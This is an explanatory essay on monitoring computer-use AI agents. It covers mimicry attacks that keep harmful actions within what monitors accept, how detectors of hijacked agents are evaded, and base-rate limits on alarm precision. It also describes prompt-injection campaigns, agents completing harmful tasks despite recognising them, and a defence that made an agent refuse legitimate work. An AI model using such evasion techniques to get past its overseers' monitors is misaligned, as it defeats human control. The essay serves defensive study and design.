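Deciding again works when the screen settles, as it does after a page has loaded. With the slowly drifting balloon, the original click would have hit, but by the time the agent had decided again, the balloon had moved out of reach. On a page that never stops moving, an agent with PUSV might therefore never click, and an attacker could exploit this to stall it.

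Updating the action took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang relocated the target with methods written for each task. Such a method could also mistake an attacker's imitation of the Pay button for the real one.

### A check that does not judge meaning

PUSV only measures whether the screen has changed, so it needs no model that an injection could mislead. It also doesn't need the user's request, a plan or any written reasoning. It stopped the switched-window attack on all three agents that Xu tested.

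For the same reason, PUSV can't detect whether a click serves the user. If the agent has been persuaded by an e-mail to pay a £900 deposit, the screen stays the same, so the payment goes through. PUSV also passes misclicks, clicks prompted by a doctored invoice and click commands rewritten by tampered software, because it checks whatever position it is given.

PUSV can also miss small changes that matter. An account number on a payment form takes up perhaps 1,000 pixels, well below the limit of about 4,100. If the number is far enough from the Pay button and changes while the agent is deciding to click, PUSV would allow the click. Jiang and colleagues' monitor would detect the new text, provided the form is a web page that it can read.

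*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a check that does judge meaning. It examines an image of the click target along with the agent's stated reason for clicking. It can catch a misclick or a dangerous action even when the screen hasn't changed. According to Xu, someone has to compile the permitted targets and intentions for each place where the agent is used. A designer who combines this check with PUSV should run PUSV last, because the screen can change again while the other check is judging the click.

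## Mimicry: attacks that stay within what is allowed

Every monitor described so far accepts some behaviour and raises an alarm at the rest. An attacker who knows roughly what a monitor accepts can look for a way to do harm while keeping the attack's visible behaviour within those limits. This is called a mimicry attack. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out when such an attack exists against monitors of the kind that Forrest and colleagues had built from sequences of system calls.

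### When an attack can pass unseen

Let *A* be the set of all sequences of operations that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack can succeed unseen if and only if

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence belongs to both sets.

Suppose a small logging program normally either reads a file, or reads it and then adds a line. The monitor records only the order of the calls, so *A* contains two sequences. An attacker has taken over the program and wants to add a line to the computer's password file.

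| Sequence | In *A* (no alarm)? | In *M* (achieves the goal)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open, read, close` | Yes | No | Correctly allowed |
| `open, write, close` | No | Yes | Correct alarm |
| `open, close` | No | No | False alarm |
| `open, read, write, close` | Yes | Yes | Missed attack |

The `read` in the last row has no effect on the attack, but it makes the sequence match one the monitor accepts. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can be used as padding in this way. An attack therefore has a huge number of versions, and the attacker needs only one that is in *A*.

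A program can search for a version of an attack that the monitor would accept. Forrest's monitor accepts or rejects each call based only on the five before it, so the program can describe exactly which sequences the monitor accepts and which carry out the attack, then compute their overlap. This took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments. A defender can run the same search before installing a monitor to find out which attacks it would miss.

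Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works and can predict most of *A*. This is plausible for common software, because a program behaves much the same on similar machines. They also assume that taking over the program causes no system calls, so the monitor can detect only what the attacker does afterwards. This second assumption nearly always holds for a computer-use agent. Reading an injection isn't a separate action, so a monitor that compares actions can't detect the attack until the agent starts to follow the injected instructions.

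### The file server

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a successor to Forrest's system and the only such detector whose source code they could obtain. pH also slows a program when it behaves unusually, and the delay doubles with each recent mismatch. Wagner and Soto trained pH on the file server wuftpd, using hundreds of downloads over two days, and picked a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the attack in its original form.

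At first, their search found no version that would pass, because the attack used calls that never appeared in the server's normal runs, including two that opened a command shell for the intruder. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the attack to add an account with full privileges to the password file instead of opening a shell. This version needed eight calls, and the search found a sequence of about 135 calls that contained all eight and caused no mismatches, so even the strictest alarm threshold would have missed it.

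They confirmed that a stricter monitor related to pH accepted the sequence, but they never turned it into a working attack, and they tested only one attack on one program. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often real attackers could exploit it. The monitor still limited the attacker, who had to give up the shell and do a different kind of harm.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) independently reached a similar result in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. They began with the detector's blind spots and modified common attacks to fit into them, for example by replacing a call that the program never makes with an equivalent call that it does make.

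### Changing the data and keeping the order

An attacker may not need to disguise a sequence. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, attacked file-transfer, web and remote-login servers by changing only values in memory, while the programs kept running their own code.

One attack targeted a later version of the same file server, wuftpd. When a user logs in, wuftpd stores the user's identity number in memory. It briefly takes on full privileges for certain operations, then uses the stored number to return to the user's own privileges. Chen and colleagues logged in as an ordinary user and exploited a flaw to change the stored number to 0, which stands for the administrator. The server then kept full privileges after such an operation, so they could replace the password file using its normal download and upload commands.

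Wagner and Dean's monitor accepts every path through a program's source code, which guarantees that it raises no false alarms. It would not detect this attack, because the server never leaves those paths.

These attacks took more work than the usual kind because they depended on how each program used its data. Chen and colleagues failed to build one for the mail program sendmail, which they knew less well. To demonstrate their attack on a remote-login server, they had to switch off a checksum test. They argued that a determined attacker could acquire the necessary knowledge. Twenty years later, Chong (2025) concluded in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that the threat had still not been adequately addressed.

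Changing the data is much easier with an agent. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software's memory, because the agent is supposed to read values from places where outsiders can write. The doctored invoice is an attack of this type.

### Detectors that look at the whole computer

Newer detectors use more context than a list of calls. They build a provenance graph, which records the processes each process started, the files it read and the servers it connected to. A model trained on graphs of harmless activity then scores new graphs by how much they differ from those.

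In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested five of these detectors, two of which they had to rebuild. They left each attack unchanged and added harmless-looking activity around it, such as processes that behaved like ordinary web browsing. Across over 100 recorded attacks, this method evaded all five detectors every time.

On one data set, evading the detectors StreamSpot and Unicorn took about 40,000 extra links in the graph, or 14% of the size of an average harmless graph. Evading ProvDetector took only about 9,000, or 3%, because it judges a graph by a small, fixed number of unusual paths. Running the three detectors together didn't help, since the researchers found a combination of additions that evaded all three.

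The attacker didn't need to know the detectors' exact settings either. When Goyal and colleagues changed an important setting without adapting the attacks, the evasion rate stayed at 100% in all but one case, where it fell to 86%. On a live test machine, an attacker who could read the logs evaded all three detectors, while one who knew only that the victim used Firefox fully evaded two and partly evaded the third.

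Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) report that mimicry attacks work less well on newer detectors, which model the context of each process or file separately. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that no earlier approach had fully solved the problem of manipulated graphs and, in *MirGuard*, proposed a detector designed to withstand them.

For agents, this is a reason to be careful with monitors that give a whole run a single score, because an attacker may be able to dilute one harmful payment with a hundred harmless clicks. If a monitor judges each action separately, as PlanGuard and DeAction do, the attack succeeds only if the monitor accepts the payment. However, judging every action also creates more opportunities for false alarms.

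### Accepting less, and what it costs

A designer can respond by shrinking *A*. Wagner and Soto recommended checking each call's arguments as well as the order of calls. In the logging example, the monitor would then detect that `open` refers to the password file, not the log. They also suggested recording which calls fail, because some padding consists of calls that fail and so do nothing.

Chen and colleagues expected argument checks to catch some of their own attacks, such as one that made a web server start a command shell. The attack on the remote-login server changed a yes-or-no value in memory that recorded whether the user had given the right password. Argument checks would not catch it, because no system call had an unusual argument. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a monitor could learn precise enough rules from past arguments without raising too many false alarms. Praetor,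 which learns the usual arguments of an agent's tool calls, had this difficulty when the agent's tools changed.

Another option is to track where data came from. TaintCheck, which Chen and colleagues discuss, marks data from outside the program and raises an alarm if the program uses it in a dangerous way, for example as an argument to a system call. This would catch some of their attacks, but it also raises false alarms, because some programs have good reasons to pass outside data to system calls. It also made programs run 5 to 37 times slower. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* describes a related approach, based on the fact that almost all such attacks write data to places the program's author didn't intend.

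Tracking takes less computation for agents, because the monitor only has to follow a few values through a few dozen steps. It still raises false alarms, as when Agent-Sentry blocked bill payments, because the user may want the agent to use an account number that came from an outside source.

The designer can also tighten the specification by removing every behaviour the program doesn't need. If the logging program no longer had to add lines, the monitor could reject `open, read, write, close` and the overlap with *M* would disappear. Rejecting that sequence while the program still has to add lines would cause a false alarm every time it does so.

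Writing precise rules also takes work. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes maintaining the rules for network monitors as a critical bottleneck. In the study, ten experts assessed rules drafted by language models and found them only partly fit for use, because many were not specific enough and 12% of cases contained logical errors. An agent's planner has to do a similar task for every new request.

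Some tightening takes little work. Chen and colleagues noted that two of their attacks would have failed if the programs had kept sensitive values in memory for a shorter time. The file server could have fetched the user's identity from the operating system just before it took on full privileges. Similarly, an agent's designer can have trusted software look up a saved payee's account number immediately before a payment, rather than rely on a copy in the agent's notes that an injection could alter.

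### What fits inside each comparison

Each way of comparing intent and action defines its own *A*, in Wagner and Soto's terms. The table assumes that the monitor makes no errors.

| Action compared with | What the monitor accepts | Harm that fits inside |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Any action that plausibly serves the request | Running a malicious installation script when the user asked for the program to be installed |
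| A trusted plan | The planned steps, with blanks filled in from the screen | Making the planned payment to the attacker's account |
| The agent's step reasoning | Any action the agent has just announced | Paying a £900 deposit after an injection has persuaded the agent that it is due |
| The effect on screen | Any click that lands on its target and has the expected result | Any harmful action that the agent carries out without a slip |

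Checking an action by its effect on screen leaves the attacker the most room to go undetected, because a click on Pay works the same way whoever benefits. Checking it against the agent's reasoning leaves almost as much room if the attacker can influence what the agent believes, and vague reasoning adds to that room.

A trusted plan is much narrower, but its blanks and branches still leave room for attacks, and branch steering exploits the branches. The amount of room depends on the task. If the user asks only for a summary of the week's e-mails, the plan contains no payment, so for an attacker who wants money, no member of *M* is in *A*. An attacker who wants to mislead the user can still stay within the plan, because a false summary takes exactly the same steps as a true one. Wagner and Soto imagined a similar case, in which a hijacked mail program changes "is" to "isn't" in every third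 message from the company's chief executive without making any suspicious system calls.

Requiring an action to pass every comparison narrows the attacker's choice to

*A*(request) ∩ *A*(plan) ∩ *A*(reasoning) ∩ *A*(screen) ∩ *M*.

This rules out the £900 deposit, which isn't in the plan. However, the doctored invoice is in all four sets, so adding comparisons doesn't rule it out. False alarms also add up, because an honest action can now fail any of four checks.

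An attacker who has taken over a server process, as in Wagner and Soto's study, can issue any sequence of calls, but one who plants an injection can only try to influence a model, which may ignore part of the text or carry it out badly. A long, carefully padded sequence would therefore be less reliable against an agent. The attacker rarely needs one, though, because an agent's ordinary behaviour is so varied that a single harmful click may not look unusual.

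### Harmless instructions and harmful results

Some harmful actions fit the user's request, the broadest description of what the user wants, even when no attacker has given the agent instructions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 handmade desktop tasks with entirely harmless instructions. In 159 tasks, the danger is already on the screen, as when the user's link leads to a phishing page. In the other 141, the task looks normal but completing it causes harm, for example because the agent forwards a document that turns out to contain passwords.

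Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as a successful attack if the agent caused the harm in at least one run. Some of these cases have no attacker, so they are not hijacks.

| Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Open models (six tested) | Above 90% on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, taking subtasks from GPT-5 | 92.7% |

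When the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask openly for the harmful result, the success rates fell substantially. The agents could recognise harm stated in the request but often missed it when only the context revealed it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A monitor that compares actions with the request would have the same difficulty in many of these tasks. If the user asks the agent to forward a document and the agent forwards it, there is no mismatch. Ning and colleagues' definition of an aligned action excludes consequences the user wouldn't want, so DeAction might still flag the action. But it would have to detect that the document contains passwords, which is a judgement about harm and has little to do with whether the agent followed its instructions. The 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups are an exception, since clicking a pop-up usually isn't part of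 the request. Ding and colleagues didn't test DeAction or a trusted plan.

Some of the evidence never appears on screen. In the tasks with malicious code, the user asks the agent to set up a software project. Both Claude models read the project's introductory file and followed its instructions, but they never displayed the setup script before running it. A monitor that relies on screenshots would therefore have missed the script unless it opened the file itself.

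In other tasks, the agent noticed the problem and carried on. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly described one site as a "sports betting and gambling website" and then wrote the strategy guide the user had asked for. Its reasoning and its action agreed, so comparing the two would not have raised an alarm.

Attacks succeeded more often when the task was split into subtasks. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused when working alone but not when another model gave it subtasks. When they repeated these tasks, the attack success rate was 27.9% with the original instruction and 79.1% with the full list of subtasks instead. A subtask such as "type the username" reveals little about what the whole task will do. For the same reason, a monitor that compares each click only with the current subtask would presumably allow more harmful actions, so it should also receive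 the original request.

The tested defences reduced attack success, but one also made the agent refuse many legitimate tasks. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs, adding a safety instruction lowered its attack success rate from 100% to 50%, but lowered Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a monitor that reads the screen and the agent's reasoning and rewrites the reasoning when it detects a risk, cut the rate for the open model EvoCUA-8B from 100% to 24%. However, EvoCUA-8B with MirrorGuard also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, so it had become safer partly by refusing legitimate work.

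### Features that the attacker can change

A trained detector accepts whatever resembles its harmless examples, and the resemblance may be superficial. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on artificial records of tool calls, including one that used simple statistics such as how often the agent called each tool. When they changed a single feature of the attacked runs that the attacker controls, that detector's recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033, or from about three in four attacks caught to one in thirty.

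The same change reduced recall from 0.682 to zero for a detector based on the order of tool calls, and from 0.796 to 0.531 for one that also used the text of each step. Abbasi and colleagues measured only the detectors' scores and did not test whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent. On records from AgentDojo, where the feature had a slight association in the opposite direction, the change made the first type of detector catch slightly more attacks. The detectors had probably learned a quirk of how the training data was generated.

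A designer can look for this weakness by listing every feature a detector uses and asking who controls its value. The user determines the request, and trusted software can record which tool the agent called. The attacker writes the planted text and can therefore manipulate anything the detector calculates from it. Removing such features may lower the detector's score on a standard test, where attackers don't adapt to the detector. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's included attackers who adapt.

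Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten many published defences, and they can mislead language-model monitors. A monitor's high recall against a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on its recall once attackers adapt to it.

### Limiting the worst permitted action

Even if some overlap between *A* and *M* is unavoidable, a designer can reduce the harm it allows. The plan for the plumber's invoice permits one payment of no more than £500. An attacker who doctors the invoice can stay within the plan and steal up to £500, but only once. Ordinary software can enforce both limits, so the attacker can't get around them by persuading a model. The limits don't detect the theft, but they cap the loss from a successful mimicry attack.

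The same reasoning applies to actions that the user can't undo. A designer might let the agent prepare a payment to a new account but require the user to approve it on a separate device that displays the payee and the amount. This removes the final step from *A* when the agent acts alone. Approval interrupts the user each time and, as with Operator's confirmations, works only if the user reads what they approve.

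## False alarms when attacks are rare

A monitor can have high recall and a low false-positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. This happens when attacks are so rare that the small share of harmless cases it flags far outnumbers them.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a monitor checks *N* cases, which could be single clicks or whole sessions (everything the agent does for one request). Let *π* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. There are *πN* attacks, so the monitor raises *πRN* real alarms. It also raises (1 − *π*)*FN* false alarms at the harmless cases. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

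Precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to illustrate why most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, then 100 people in a million are sick, and the test finds 99 of them. But it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

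The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

real alarms : false alarms = (*π* : (1 − *π*)) × *R*/*F*.

The likelihood ratio, *R*/*F*, is how many times more likely an alarm is in an attack than in a harmless case. For half of all alarms to be real, this ratio has to equal the number of harmless cases per attack. The medical test has a likelihood ratio of 99, but it would need 9,999 because there are 9,999 healthy people for every sick one.

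### Axelsson's office network

Axelsson applied this to a hypothetical office network with a few dozen users, whose computers log a million records a day. Two attacks occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are related to attacks.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
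| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

When attacks are this rare, a third of the alarms are false even if the monitor catches every attack record and flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. Missing 30% of the attack records lowers precision only from 67% to 58%, but a higher false-positive rate can make the alarms almost worthless.

If the software groups every ten records into one event, the same false-positive rate produces one false alarm a day instead of ten. Axelsson worried that staff would learn to ignore the alarms even if they had time to investigate them all. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

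An experiment with people supervising an AI agent fits Axelsson's prediction that people stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always false. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asks the user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. In the experiment, which had 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The requests aren't alarms, though, since most appear when nothing is suspicious, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace them.

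### Detectors of hijacked agents

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In an October 2026 study, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to measure the effect on precision.

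Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves. They measured each one's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

One detector combined counts of the tools an agent had called with simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. On AgentDrift, a set of artificial records of tool calls, it had an AUROC of 0.879, which looks respectable. At the threshold the researchers had fixed on the training data, it caught 77.1% of the attacked runs and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones. Its precision depends on the base rate like this:

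| Share of runs that are attacked | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

When 2% of runs are attacks, there are about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. A detector that ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.936, still had a precision of only 23.8%.

Precision also depends on the choice of harmless runs. About a quarter of the harmless test runs were hard negatives, which a detector can easily mistake for attacks. The first detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. With the same detector, an accounts department whose agents pay new suppliers every day would presumably see more false alarms than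 one whose agents only sort e-mail.

The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. These results are for AgentDojo:

| Model used for AlignmentCheck | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The stronger model caught slightly fewer attacks, but its alarms were over three times as likely to be real. The 32% precision estimate is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because the test contained only 392 harmless runs. Some of Claude's alarms were refusals to answer, which the monitor's rules count as alarms, and excluding them lowers its false-positive rate to 2.8%. On AgentDrift, however, Claude flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs, many of which were hard negatives, and its precision at a 2% base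 rate fell to 5.4%.

### New tools and new data

A detector's false-positive rate can also rise after deployment, because the agent starts using tools that weren't in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from three detectors trained on AgentDrift.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all tools known | False-positive rate, no tools known |
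|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

As the share of tool calls involving unknown tools grew, the best detector became the worst, and the ranking had already changed by the time that share reached about half. The detector that used the order of tools represented every unknown tool by the same input. Because that input never occurred in training, the detector treated most runs as suspicious. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unknown. The AUROC still fell, but only to 0.794.

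Detectors did worse when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same methods reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo isn't unusually hard.

Part of the reason is that the detectors had learned how each data set was made. The most accurate detector on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.999, relied only on which words and word pairs appeared in a run. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs but in only 5% of the attacked ones, because the program that generated the data used different templates for the two kinds of run. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks were enough to separate attacked from harmless runs almost perfectly, but real attackers are unlikely to use those same phrases.

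AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither set, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both models. This suggests that comparing actions with the user's request works better in new settings than learning patterns from one set of records. However, the score may overstate how well the monitor works in new settings, because Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it for those tasks.

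A computer-use agent has few tools, but it constantly encounters new websites and applications. A detector that learned which sites an agent visits would probably face the same problem as one that learned tool names. The owner of either detector would need to measure its false-positive rate on the agent's own harmless sessions before relying on its alarms.

### DeAction at a realistic base rate

The test of DeAction, the monitor that checks each step against the user's request, was also full of attacks and errors. The best version that Ning and colleagues tested reached a precision of 89.9% with 44% of the steps misaligned, at a recall of 76.8% and a false-positive rate of about 6.8%. If those two rates stay the same, 10,000 steps would produce these alarms:

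| Misaligned steps | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,417 (44%, as in the test) | 3,392 | 380 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 768 | 612 | 56% |
| 100 (1%) | 77 | 674 | 10% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 680 | 1% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. With 1 misaligned step in 100, nine out of ten alarms are false. "Misaligned" also includes the agent's own mistakes, so fewer than one in ten alarms would come from a hijack.

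### From steps to sessions

A monitor that checks every step can make a mistake at every step. Suppose it raises a false alarm at a share *f* of harmless steps, and these errors are independent of each other. The share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm, for sessions of *n* steps, is then

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per step | Sessions of 30 steps | Sessions of 300 steps |
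|---|---|---|
| 6.8% (DeAction's best version) | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 0.7% | 19% | 88% |
| 3 in a million | 0.009% | 0.09% |

In the poker experiment, 0.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's moves differed from the one it had just announced. Even at that rate per step, an alarm triggered by any mismatch would flag about one in five harmless 30-step sessions.

Errors aren't independent. If a rotating advertisement confuses the monitor, it may do so repeatedly in the same session, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions than the formula predicts. The formula still shows how quickly small error rates add up as tasks get longer.

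The last row of the table shows the highest false-positive rate at which at least half of the flagged sessions contain a real hijack. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is hijacked and the monitor catches 90% of hijacks. It then raises an average of 0.9 real alarms per 10,000 sessions, so it can raise at most about 0.9 false ones, which is a false-positive rate of 0.009% per session. If a session has 30 steps, that is about 3 false alarms per million steps.

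Showing that a monitor has such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms in *m* independent harmless steps, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*m*. Showing that the rate is below 3 in a million therefore takes about a million harmless steps without a false alarm. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 1,264 aligned steps in Ning and colleagues' test set could still have a rate as high as about 0.24%.

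Long sessions can raise recall, because a hijack that takes several steps gives the monitor several chances to detect it. If recall is 76.8% per step and errors are independent, a monitor would catch at least one of three malicious steps 99% of the time. But a monitor that misses the first step because the injection looks legitimate will probably miss the next two for the same reason. An alarm at a later step may also come too late to stop a harmful action such as a payment.

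### How common injections are

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of everyday sessions in which an agent is hijacked, although there are measurements of how many web pages contain injections.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They got 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Most of the other matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A detector that only looked for these phrases would therefore have had a precision of 43%. When Google scanned the archive, most of its initial matches were also harmless text about prompt injection.

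Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services to the confirmed injections, for a total of 15,387. Few were attempts to hijack an agent for gain. More than half were meant to disrupt whatever AI system was reading the page, typically by asking for random numbers or nonsense. Thousands were meant to stop AI systems from reusing the page's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

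Most of them were also hidden from people, in places such as page headers and comments in the code. Only 236 were clearly visible when the researchers opened the pages in a browser. A computer-use agent that relies on screenshots would not see text in a header, although it might read some of the faint or tiny text the researchers counted as hidden. An agent that also receives the page's code or text could encounter many more.

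Models usually don't follow the injections they read. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot of the page as displayed. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs.

Based on these numbers, sessions that include a page with an injection can be far more common than hijacked sessions. If an agent opened 20 pages chosen at random from the archive in each session, about 1 session in 6,200 would include a page with an injection. If the agent followed 1.1% of those injections, it would follow one in about 1 session in 560,000, and most of those instructions would be to do something nonsensical.

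However, agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can make their own pages more likely to be chosen. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two real campaigns, found by the security firm Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search engines so that their pages would appear high in the results. One page was disguised as software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, the agent made the payment with four of them. An agent looking for that software would have had a far higher chance of being hijacked than the calculation suggests.

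The web surveys also leave out e-mail, private documents and most social media, and they can't detect injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases would miss the claim about a £900 deposit, because the claim contains no instruction to ignore anything. Malicious injections are also increasing. Google found 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025, although most were still crude.

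The base rate therefore varies a lot between users, and it can rise suddenly when someone targets a company. It also depends on how well the agent itself resists attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards. If a new model halves the number of successful attacks while the monitor's error rates stay the same, the precision of an alarm that was already rarely correct also roughly halves.

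Failed attacks make false alarms harder to count. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, AlignmentCheck with the open model flagged 21% of 4,987 runs in which the attack had failed, compared with 6% for the version with Claude. These alarms are false if the monitor is meant to detect hijacked agents, but a security team might still want to know about the attempts. A published precision figure means little unless it is clear how the researchers counted such cases.

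### Checking only consequential actions

Checking fewer actions can reduce false alarms. In the plumber example, the agent may take 30 steps, but only the payment can cost the user money. If the monitor checks only that step, a false-positive rate of 0.7% affects 0.7% of harmless sessions instead of 19%. If 1 session in 10,000 is hijacked, half of the alarms will be real at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 per payment, instead of 3 in a million per step. The allowed rate is 30 times higher, but still hard to achieve.

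Roughly, auto mode, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, examines the agent's tool calls but aims to block only those that are irreversible or destructive, or that affect something outside the user's environment. The blog gu-log (2026), summarizing Anthropic's tests, reports that the first of its two stages raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and that the full system lowered this to 0.4%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, also summarizing Anthropic's tests, reports that auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

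Auto mode's recall of 83% and false-positive rate of 0.4% give a likelihood ratio of about 208. That is much better than DeAction's 11, though the two systems faced different tests. But if 1 tool call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of auto mode's alarms would be real. The recall figure is also uncertain because it is based on 52 examples of overeager agents, not hijacked ones.

For a computer-use agent, the monitor first has to recognise which clicks are consequential, and the click commands alone don't show this. If the monitor mistakes the Pay button for a link to the next page, it won't check the payment. An attacker might also divide the harm into steps that each look minor, such as copying a password into a note and later sharing the note.

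### Narrow signals

A designer can also look for actions that a harmless agent would almost never take. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages that told an agent to send a secret key to the attacker's server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 attacked runs and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

Zero false alarms in 120 cases is weak evidence that they are rare, since the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. The better argument is that a harmless agent has no reason to contact an address it has never seen. But relying on the address also limits the signal, because outside an experiment the defender doesn't know the attacker's address in advance.

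Lan and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic version, a list of approved domains. It blocked every attempt to contact an outside server in 30 attacked runs. Such a list suits an agent that works with a few internal systems, but an agent that browses the web would set off a false alarm at almost every new site. Attackers can also send data through a legitimate site they have broken into, or through an approved site that forwards visitors elsewhere. The experiments used one small model and fairly simple attacks.

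APEX's unique markers provide an equally narrow signal without a list, because a marker rarely appears in a proposed action for an innocent reason. All such signals have low recall against other kinds of attack. For example, when an agent pays a doctored invoice through the user's real bank, the payment involves neither a marker nor the attacker's server.

### Making alarms cheap

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if responding to it costs little. Suppose the response prevents a loss of *L* when the alarm is real, and costs *c* each time. It is worthwhile on average if

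precision × *L* > *c*.

If the detector's precision is 1% and an attack could steal £500, checking an alarm prevents an average loss of at most £5. That is too little to justify half an hour of an analyst's time, but enough to justify having the agent reconsider its action, which costs a few pence and takes a few seconds.

DeAction's correction loop is a low-overhead response of this kind. Auto mode also lets the agent try another approach after a block, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't establish that because it doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones. A false-positive rate of 0.4% per call would by itself flag 11% of harmless sessions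 with 30 tool calls, if the errors were independent.

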